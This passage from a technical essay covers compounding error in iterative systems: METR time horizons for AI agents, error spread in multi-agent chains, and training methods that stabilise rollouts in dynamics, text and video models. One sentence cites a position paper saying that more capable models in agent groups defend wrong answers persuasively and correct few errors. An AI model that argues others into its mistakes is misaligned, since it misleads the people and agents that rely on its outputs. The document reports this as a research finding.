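METR's best-known measurement is an agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, and finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Unlike the horizon of a rollout, which counts passes, the time horizon is measured in human working time. The agent's own running time is usually several times shorter.

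METR's tasks are mostly in software. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. The update adds tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

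These figures are inconsistent with any claim that compounding error confines language models to short tasks. They are compatible with the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, which allows a longer horizon whenever the error rate falls. But the formula predicts the shape of the success curve poorly. At a constant error rate, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, should be 32 per cent of its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon should then have been 44 minutes, but it was 25. GPT-5 thus failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through these two points, also gives it a higher success rate on long tasks than the formula does, 23 per cent compared with 5 per cent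 at ten hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another departure from a constant failure rate per minute. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeded on 95 per cent of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46 per cent of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, but compounding need not be the cause, because tasks that take people longer also tend to require harder ideas.

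METR's choice of tasks also limits what we can learn about loops from the horizon. METR excludes work that can be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task. A long running sum would take a person hours but contains nothing difficult. A model could do well on METR's tasks and badly on long sums, or the reverse.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, provides the best evidence on repairs. It attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The first two correspond to a lower e and a higher r in the two-state model.

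The time horizons are uncertain. Cotra reports an estimate for Opus 4.6 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

### Success on everyday work

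Horizons are much shorter on the work that companies give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs trained models.

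*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam's figures put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. If the error rate were constant, 46% success on three-hour tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, so the mistakes are again concentrated in some tasks. The large differences between kinds of work are a more likely reason for this than the number of steps.

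In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Everyday tasks often have no test that an agent can run to find its mistakes, so it would be less likely to fix them. These tasks also depend on unwritten knowledge and judgement, so the shortfall can't be attributed to compounding error alone.

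### Several models in a chain

Many systems pass work between several language models, for example from a planner to a programmer to a reviewer. If five models in a row each make a harmful mistake 5 per cent of the time and nobody corrects it, 23 per cent of the results will be wrong. A check that catches 80 per cent of the mistakes after every stage reduces this to about 5 per cent.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) followed a single error through groups of language-model agents. The researchers planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions and recorded what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. In chains, the claim spread from one agent to the next, so the share rose in steps. In more densely connected groups, an agent can receive the claim from several others at once and is then more likely to adopt it. If two agents each had an independent 30 per cent chance of passing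 on the claim, the combined chance would be 51 per cent. The paper describes the early spread with the spectral radius of the connection matrix, which also determines how small errors grow when a linear step is repeated. Ordinary mistakes in messages may spread less easily than the planted claim, because an agent's instructions carry more authority.

Better models may not be enough to stop errors from compounding. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that more capable models defend wrong answers more persuasively.

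*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of whether teams complete more tasks than single agents. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with about the same total computation for a single agent as for a team. In one structure, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, a coordinating agent assigned the work and reviewed it. The table shows the average success rates on two of the six sets of tasks.

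| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% |
| Team with a coordinator | 63% | 28% |
| Separate agents, answers joined | At least 55% | 17% |

Every kind of team beat the single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts such as reading company filings and searching the news, but did worse than the single agent on the planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

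Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not amplification factors in a loop, and the separate agents worked in parallel, so none of them received another's mistakes. A more direct measure, the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3 overall, though it reached 1.9 for separate agents on the planning tasks.

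The records of the planning tasks suggest that the cause was coordination rather than compounding error. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Because the computation budget was fixed, the team's messages used up computation that the single agent spent on the task.

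## Methods that stabilise a loop and what they cost

After each pass, the error in a loop is roughly the one-step error plus J times the old error. A remedy can reduce the one-step error on the inputs that the loop produces, reduce how much J amplifies the old error, or remove some of the old error before the next pass. A proof checker removes error by rejecting wrong steps, but most loops have no such checker.

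### Using the recording as the expert

DAgger improves a policy by asking an expert to label the situations the policy gets into. A model that predicts a system's next state has no such expert. To label a predicted state, someone would have to put the real system into that state and watch what happens. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues point out in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that this can be dangerous, as with a helicopter flying upside down. It can also be impossible, because a model may predict a position that a pendulum on a rigid rod cannot reach.

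Data as Demonstrator, which Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) introduced in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, takes the labels from the existing recordings:

1. A program trains a model on recorded pairs of consecutive states.
2. The model starts from the first state of each recording and runs on its own output.
3. The program pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one moment later. The prediction for step 7, for example, gets the recorded state at step 8 as its target.
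4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new model.
5. After several rounds, it keeps the model with the lowest error on validation recordings.

The guarantee resembles DAgger's. With enough rounds and a suitable learning method, at least one of the models has an error on its own rollouts close to or below the lowest average error that any single model of the chosen type could reach on the inputs from all the rounds.

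Venkatraman and colleagues tested Data as Demonstrator on linear models of a toy car on a slotted track, with positions scaled from 0 to 1. The method made little difference at 50 steps ahead, where its error was 0.0120 compared with 0.0125 for a standard method. At 300 steps, its error was 0.029 compared with 0.541. The standard model's largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, which multiplies an error by about 38 over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986, so the new training pairs reduced amplification as well as one-step error.

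The gains were smaller where the standard model was less unstable. The 300-step error fell by only 9 per cent on a second recording of the car, and the standard model was better at some shorter horizons.

### Targets that no longer fit the input

Data as Demonstrator trains the model to map its own predicted state to the recorded next state, which is correct for the recorded state but not necessarily for the predicted one. Suppose the true rule is x → 0.95x, the recorded state is 1 and the model has predicted 1.2. The real system would go from 1.2 to 1.14, but the training target is 0.95, so the model is trained to remove the whole error in one step.

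This helps if 1.2 never occurs in the real system, because the model then learns to return to familiar states. But if another recording contains a real state of 1.2 followed by 1.14, the model has two targets for the same input and will learn something in between. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can prevent the method from finding a good model.

Chaotic systems make the conflict worse, because the rollout and the recording drift apart even if the model is perfect. Suppose the predicted and recorded states have the same average and variance, and a correlation of ρ. The linear rule that best fits the targets then shrinks deviations from the average to ρ times their correct size. It halves them when ρ = 0.5 and always predicts the average when ρ = 0. This shrinkage appears as blur on a weather map or in a video.

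Scheduled sampling, from Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), addresses a similar problem in text generation. Training begins with teacher forcing, then gradually replaces more and more of the true previous tokens with tokens the model generated. The target remains the next token of the original text. The method contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) proved that scheduled sampling has the wrong training objective. In a language with only two texts, AA and BB, which are equally common, the second letter always matches the first. But when scheduled sampling replaces the first letter with the model's own choice, that choice has no connection to the recorded second letter. If the model wrote A, the target is still B half of the time, so the best prediction for the second letter is 50 per cent A and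 50 per cent B.

If the program keeps the true first letter in half of the examples, the best prediction gives the matching letter a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A perfectly trained model would then write AB or BA a quarter of the time. If the program kept none of the true first letters, the model would write AB or BA half of the time, because it would learn how common each letter is at each position and ignore what came before. More data cannot help, since the fault is in the training objective. Huszár suggests that the method worked in the competition partly because training stopped before the model reached this solution.

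### The cost of training through many passes

Unrolled training can avoid some of these problems by calculating how each pass affects the later ones, as in the fine-tuning of the cumene plant's networks. But the training program normally has to store the intermediate results of every pass until it has worked backwards through them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of passes.

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021) report in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* that networks that reconstruct medical images by repeated correction usually train with only 5 to 10 passes, partly because of memory limits. When they ran such networks for more passes than in training, the images got much worse. A deep equilibrium model avoids the memory limit, but it works only for loops that should settle.

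Another difficulty is that derivatives can explode or vanish over a long rollout, as they do in some reinforcement learning agents. In a chaotic system, they grow by a factor of about 22,000 over ten Lyapunov times, so an update based on them mostly reflects tiny details of the starting state.

The *pushforward trick* reduces both costs. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022) runs the model for two passes but calculates derivatives only for the second. The first pass only gives the second an input with a realistic error. Training minimises the sum of the second pass's error and the ordinary one-step error. *BubbleML* (2023), a set of physics simulations for testing learned models, extends the method to any number of passes, with derivatives only for the last.

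Brandstetter and colleagues tested the pushforward trick on shock waves in a simplified fluid. They counted a rollout as failed once its average error exceeded a tenth of the largest true value. Models trained with the trick ran far longer before failing than those trained on single steps. Ignoring the derivatives of the first pass also seemed to make the model more stable. The researchers were not sure why, but suggested that a model allowed to adjust its first pass might make the errors too small to be useful for training.

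They also applied the trick to a Fourier network and had it predict several time steps per pass. Its total error on the shock waves fell from 11.93 with ordinary unrolled training to 0.54. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The rollout usually doesn't drift far from the recording in two passes, so the target is still nearly correct. The drawback is that the model never learns to make its first output more useful to the second pass.

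### Self Forcing and generated video

Video models generate a few frames at a time, using their earlier frames as input. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A video has no single correct continuation, so the next frame of a recording is a poor training target once the model has generated a slightly different scene.

In *Self Forcing*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the recorded target. During training, their model generates a whole five-second video from its own frames. Two other networks then estimate how the video should change to look more like a real video and less like the model's usual output. The main version uses a larger pretrained video model in place of real videos.

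Huszár recommended something similar in place of scheduled sampling. Ordinary training penalises a model for giving a low probability to real sequences. He proposed penalising it for producing sequences that would be improbable in real data, although this can also teach the model to leave out rarer kinds of sequence.

The next table compares training methods on a standard benchmark scored out of 100. All the models used the same design and the same type of final objective. A model that produces one compressed frame per pass needs three times as many passes as one that produces three.

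| Earlier frames used in training | Three frames per pass | One frame per pass |
|---|---|---|
| True frames (teacher forcing) | 82.3 | 78.1 |
| True frames with added noise | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| The model's own frames | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Extra passes worsened the output of both models trained on true frames, often by making colours too strong or edges too sharp. They made almost no difference to the model trained on its own frames.

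Training took about 1.5 hours on 64 high-end chips because it started from a pretrained model and used only four noise-removal steps per pass. To save memory, Huang and colleagues calculated derivatives for only one of these steps and treated all earlier frames as fixed. They acknowledge that this may limit what the model learns about long videos, and that quality still declines when a video is much longer than the training videos.

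One cause of that decline was that the program discards the oldest frames of long videos to limit memory use. At first this led to severe flickering, because the program compresses the opening frame differently from the rest and the model had always had that frame as input. Hiding the opening frame during part of the training largely solved the problem.

### What still drifts in longer videos

The frozen history is another weakness. The model stores a set of numbers for each finished frame and reads them when it generates later ones. In Self Forcing, training on later errors can improve how the model reads this memory, but not how it writes it. *Self Gradient Forcing* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first generates the video without derivatives, then keeps its frames fixed and recomputes the memory for all of them in parallel with derivatives.

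Training ran out of memory when it kept derivatives through the whole history. The two-stage method used 87 gigabytes at its peak, compared with 79 for Self Forcing, and each training step took 13 per cent longer. Both methods trained on five-second videos. Viewers then made more than 1,900 comparisons between matched pairs of 60-second or 240-second videos. They preferred the two-stage method in every setting, by 30 to 49 percentage points.

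The automatic scores are harder to interpret. In one comparison at 240 seconds, the score for subject consistency rose from 0.946 to 0.975, but the score for movement fell from 0.943 to 0.566. Zhuang and colleagues explain that sudden scene changes and deformed objects had inflated the old movement score. That is plausible, and the viewers' preferences support it, but it is also easier for a video to score well on consistency when little happens in it.

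Another limit is the larger network that supplies the training signal. *Self-Forcing++* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such networks cannot produce long videos themselves, and that the models they train often get worse beyond the training length. Its project page shows a video of 4 minutes 15 seconds, almost the longest that the underlying model can represent.

*Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured drift as the difference in image quality between the first and last five seconds of a 30-second video. Self Forcing drifted by 2.21 points and the paper's own method, which also uses partly finished versions of earlier frames, by 1.38. Two methods trained specially for long videos drifted by about 0.6. The paper also cites reports of blur and shifting colours in models that had trained on their own frames. Training on its own frames gives a model practice with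 the kind of input it will receive in the loop, but the model still makes a small error on every pass and can still amplify it.

Choosing which earlier outputs a model uses as input can also help. *Focused Forcing* (2026) describes a video generated with Self Forcing in which a dog's appearance and the background become increasingly unstable. Selecting which earlier frames to use raised the average visual quality score of long videos from 76.6 to 80.0 and made generation 1.45 times as fast.

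### Why input noise reduces amplification

A method that takes less computation is to add random noise to each training input and keep the recorded next state as the target. This acts as a penalty on the Jacobian.

Let y be the recorded next state and δ the noise, which averages zero and has the same variance, σ², in every input variable. For small noise, the model's output is f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The squared error is then

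|f(x) − y|² + 2(f(x) − y)·Jδ + |Jδ|²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise is equally likely to point either way. The last term averages to σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J, so

average loss ≈ |f(x) − y|² + σ² × (sum of squared entries of J)

The approximation leaves out a term that depends on the curvature of f, but this term is small if the model fits the data well. The second part of the loss is the penalty used to stabilise deep equilibrium models, but here it applies at every training input instead of only at fixed points.

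Noise is especially effective in directions where the data never vary. In the earlier example, x1 and x2 were equal in every recorded state, and the learned rule multiplied any gap between them by 3.1. If noise is added to the inputs but not the targets, the gap in the targets is still always zero, so the best multiplier for the gap is also zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough, and if x1 and x2 range from 0 to 1, it changes the multiplier for their average by only about 0.015 per cent.

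### When noise creates false stability

In directions where the data do vary, noise makes the model underestimate how strongly the real system responds. Suppose the true rule multiplies x by g, and the average of x² in the data is V. The linear model with the lowest average loss multiplies x by

gV/(V + σ²)

If σ² is 9 per cent of V, the noise is 30 per cent as large as a typical state. In a damped system with g = 0.95, the learned multiplier is then 0.872. When the model and the system both start from 1, the model's error peaks at about 0.35 and then fades, because both approach zero.

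With g = 1.05, the learned multiplier is 0.963. Over 50 passes, the real system grows from 1 to 11.5, while the model shrinks from 1 to 0.15. Training has turned growth into decay, even though the rollout looks well behaved. In a chaotic system like the weather, this false stability would suppress the growth that keeps conditions changing.

Brandstetter and colleagues found that noise made their rollouts more stable but less accurate. By their measure of how long a rollout lasts, training with noise did worse than training without it. Random noise also perturbs the state in many directions in which the model would never make an error. The pushforward trick can be seen as replacing random noise with the model's own errors. The multiplier is still too small, but only by about 0.01 per cent if those errors are 1 per cent as large as a typical state and unrelated to it.

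The remedy for an expanding system is to change the target. Instead of the recorded next state, the program can use G(x + δ), the state that the real system would reach from the noisy input. The loss then becomes approximately

|f(x) − G(x)|² + σ² × (sum of squared entries of J − J*)

where J* is the Jacobian of the real system. This penalises the wrong amount of amplification rather than amplification itself, and in the linear example the best multiplier is exactly g. Bangera and Gupta's training on the true Jacobian has the same aim.

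The new target requires either the system's derivatives or a simulator that can start from any state, and recordings alone provide neither. Some noisy states, such as a pendulum position off its circle, also have no true next state. A clean target is sensible when the noise breaks a known relationship, because it teaches the model to restore that relationship. If the noise leads to another possible state, the target should be the real system's response. The most stable weather models behave in roughly this way, removing random noise while allowing realistic differences to grow.

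### Hard limits on amplification

A penalty discourages amplification but doesn't rule it out, especially on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a hard limit applies to every input. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights, then applies a simple function that usually doesn't stretch differences. A program can calculate the most that each table stretches any input and divide the table by that number. No layer then has a Lipschitz constant above one, and by the composition lemma neither does the whole network. Multiplying the output by 0.99 then makes the network a contraction.

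Keeping a model's Lipschitz constant L below 1 limits the accumulated error in a rollout to ε/(1 − L), where ε is the largest one-step error on true states. This limit holds even when the rollout reaches inputs unlike the training data.

But the limit can make the one-step error ε much larger. If the true rule is x → 1.05x and the model's multiplier can't exceed 0.99, the best model allowed has a one-step error of 0.06x. Starting from x = 0.05, the true system grows to 0.57 after 50 passes, while the model's prediction falls to 0.03.

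A contraction cannot reproduce chaos or a system with two resting points. Requiring a Lipschitz constant below 1 also rules out some systems whose errors eventually vanish, such as the earlier two-variable step with eigenvalues of 0.9 and a Lipschitz constant of 2.35. Multiplying the layers' separate limits gives only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the network may be far more restricted than necessary.

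Limiting a model's slope does less harm in a solver, because only the fixed point has to be right. In the plant that returns 95 per cent of its material, with a fresh feed F and a recycle flow x, the true rule for the next recycle flow is 0.95(F + x), and the fixed point is x = 19F. A model limited to a slope of 0.9 in x can learn the rule 0.9x + 1.9F, which has the same fixed point for every feed. Its intermediate values are wrong, but it converges in about half as many passes. The same construction works for any solver with a single right answer, as long as the limit applies only to the recycled inputs.

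### Projecting the error away

The remaining methods correct the model's output between passes without changing the model. If the true state must satisfy a known equation, a program can move each prediction to the nearest state that satisfies it. Similar corrections rescale a nuclear density to the right number of particles or fix the total mass of air in a climate emulator.

For a linear equation, such as a fixed total, moving to the nearest allowed state never increases the distance from the truth, but it removes only the part of the error that breaks the equation. If a prediction is off by 3 units in a forbidden direction and 4 in an allowed one, projection reduces the total error from 5 to 4, and the remaining 4 units can still grow on the next pass. Projection therefore helps most when the model amplifies errors mainly in the forbidden directions, as the rule for x1 and x2 did.

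### Denoising during a rollout

Most relationships in a turbulent flow are too complicated to write down, so Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (*Thermalizer*, 2025) used a diffusion model to learn what the flow's states look like. They trained it on 450,000 snapshots to remove noise and estimate how much noise a state contains.

During a rollout, the diffusion model treats accumulated error as noise. After each pass, it estimates the noise level of the new state. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program adds noise of that strength and then removes noise in small steps until the level is acceptable. The model that predicts the flow needs no retraining.

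Pedersen and colleagues tested denoising on two turbulent flows. In the first, a fluid driven by a steady force, the uncorrected rollout became visibly unstable after about 3,500 passes and had completely diverged by 5,000. In the second, a simplified two-layer ocean or atmosphere, the uncorrected rollouts diverged after about 4,000 passes. With denoising, all the rollouts stayed stable for 10,000 passes, and further runs reached 100,000.

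The comparison somewhat understates how stable the uncorrected models can be. One of the networks for the two-layer flow remained stable for 20,000 to 50,000 passes when it was trained on four passes at a time, but the researchers reduced the training to two passes at a time to match the other models. Longer unrolled training had therefore delayed the instability several-fold without any denoising. One of the networks for the first flow also often remained stable for much longer than 5,000 passes.

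Estimating the noise takes about 60 per cent as much computation as a normal pass, and the program has to do it on every pass. Denoising can take little computation, averaging about 140 steps in a rollout of 10,000 passes for the most efficient model. The user must also find two thresholds by trial and error for every pair of models, and the results depend strongly on the thresholds chosen.

Even with denoising, the rollouts stopped matching the reference simulation after the first few hundred passes, as one would expect in a chaotic system. They reproduced the flow's long-run statistics better, although the two-layer rollouts had too little kinetic energy after 100,000 passes. The method also assumes that these statistics don't change, so it would need modification for a climate with seasons or a warming trend.

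### Fresh observations

A measurement of the real system can replace the accumulated error with a much smaller one. Suppose the one-step error is at most 0.01 and L is 1.1. Without resets, the bound on the error after 50 passes is 11.6. If an exact measurement replaces the state every 10 passes, the error never exceeds

0.01 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1)/0.1 = 0.16

however long the loop runs. The table shows the bound for other intervals.

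| Passes between resets | Largest error before a reset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 11.6 |

To keep the error below 0.1, the loop needs a reset at least every 7 passes. The measurement used for a reset has an error too, and the loop amplifies it. An initial error of 0.02 grows to 0.052 in 10 passes, raising the error bound from 0.16 to 0.21.

Sensors often measure only part of the state, so a correction may leave some of the error in place. Ten passes with L = 1.1 multiply an existing error by 2.59, so a correction every 10 passes has to remove more than 61 per cent of the error to keep it bounded. If each correction removes half, the error can still grow by a factor of 1.3 from one correction to the next, and the bound increases without limit. If each removes 70 per cent, the bound settles at 0.72. The same arithmetic applies to projection and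 denoising.

A drone can measure its position after every action, but nobody can observe next month's weather or the result of a plan that a robot hasn't carried out. Reinforcement learning works around this by starting many short rollouts from recorded states, but these rollouts don't predict as far ahead.

For a policy, observing more often isn't always better, as the results on action chunking showed.

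### Choosing between the methods

Developers can combine these methods, since each leaves part of the problem unsolved. The table lists what each one changes, what trade-offs it brings and how it is known to fail.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as Demonstrator | One-step error on the model's own states | Repeated rollouts and retraining | Conflicting targets |
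| Scheduled sampling | One-step error after the model's own tokens | Generating text during training | The model learns to ignore earlier tokens |
| Pushforward trick | One-step error on the model's own states | Extra passes in training | Blur if the rollout drifts far from the recording |
| Unrolled training with all derivatives | One-step error and amplification | Memory, and unstable derivatives in chaotic systems | Poor results beyond the trained number of passes |
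| Self Forcing | One-step error on the model's own frames | A larger model to guide training | Drift in videos longer than those in training |
| Noise with a clean target | Amplification | Some one-step accuracy | False stability in systems that expand |
| Noise with the true response as target | Difference from the system's own amplification | A simulator or known derivatives | No valid target for impossible states |
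| Lipschitz limit | Worst-case amplification | A less flexible model | Cannot represent chaos or several resting points |
| Projection | Accumulated error | A known equation | Errors that satisfy the equation remain |
| Denoising | Accumulated error | A second network and careful tuning | Believable states with slightly wrong statistics |
| Fresh observations | Accumulated error | Repeated measurements | Unavailable for the future or for imagined plans |
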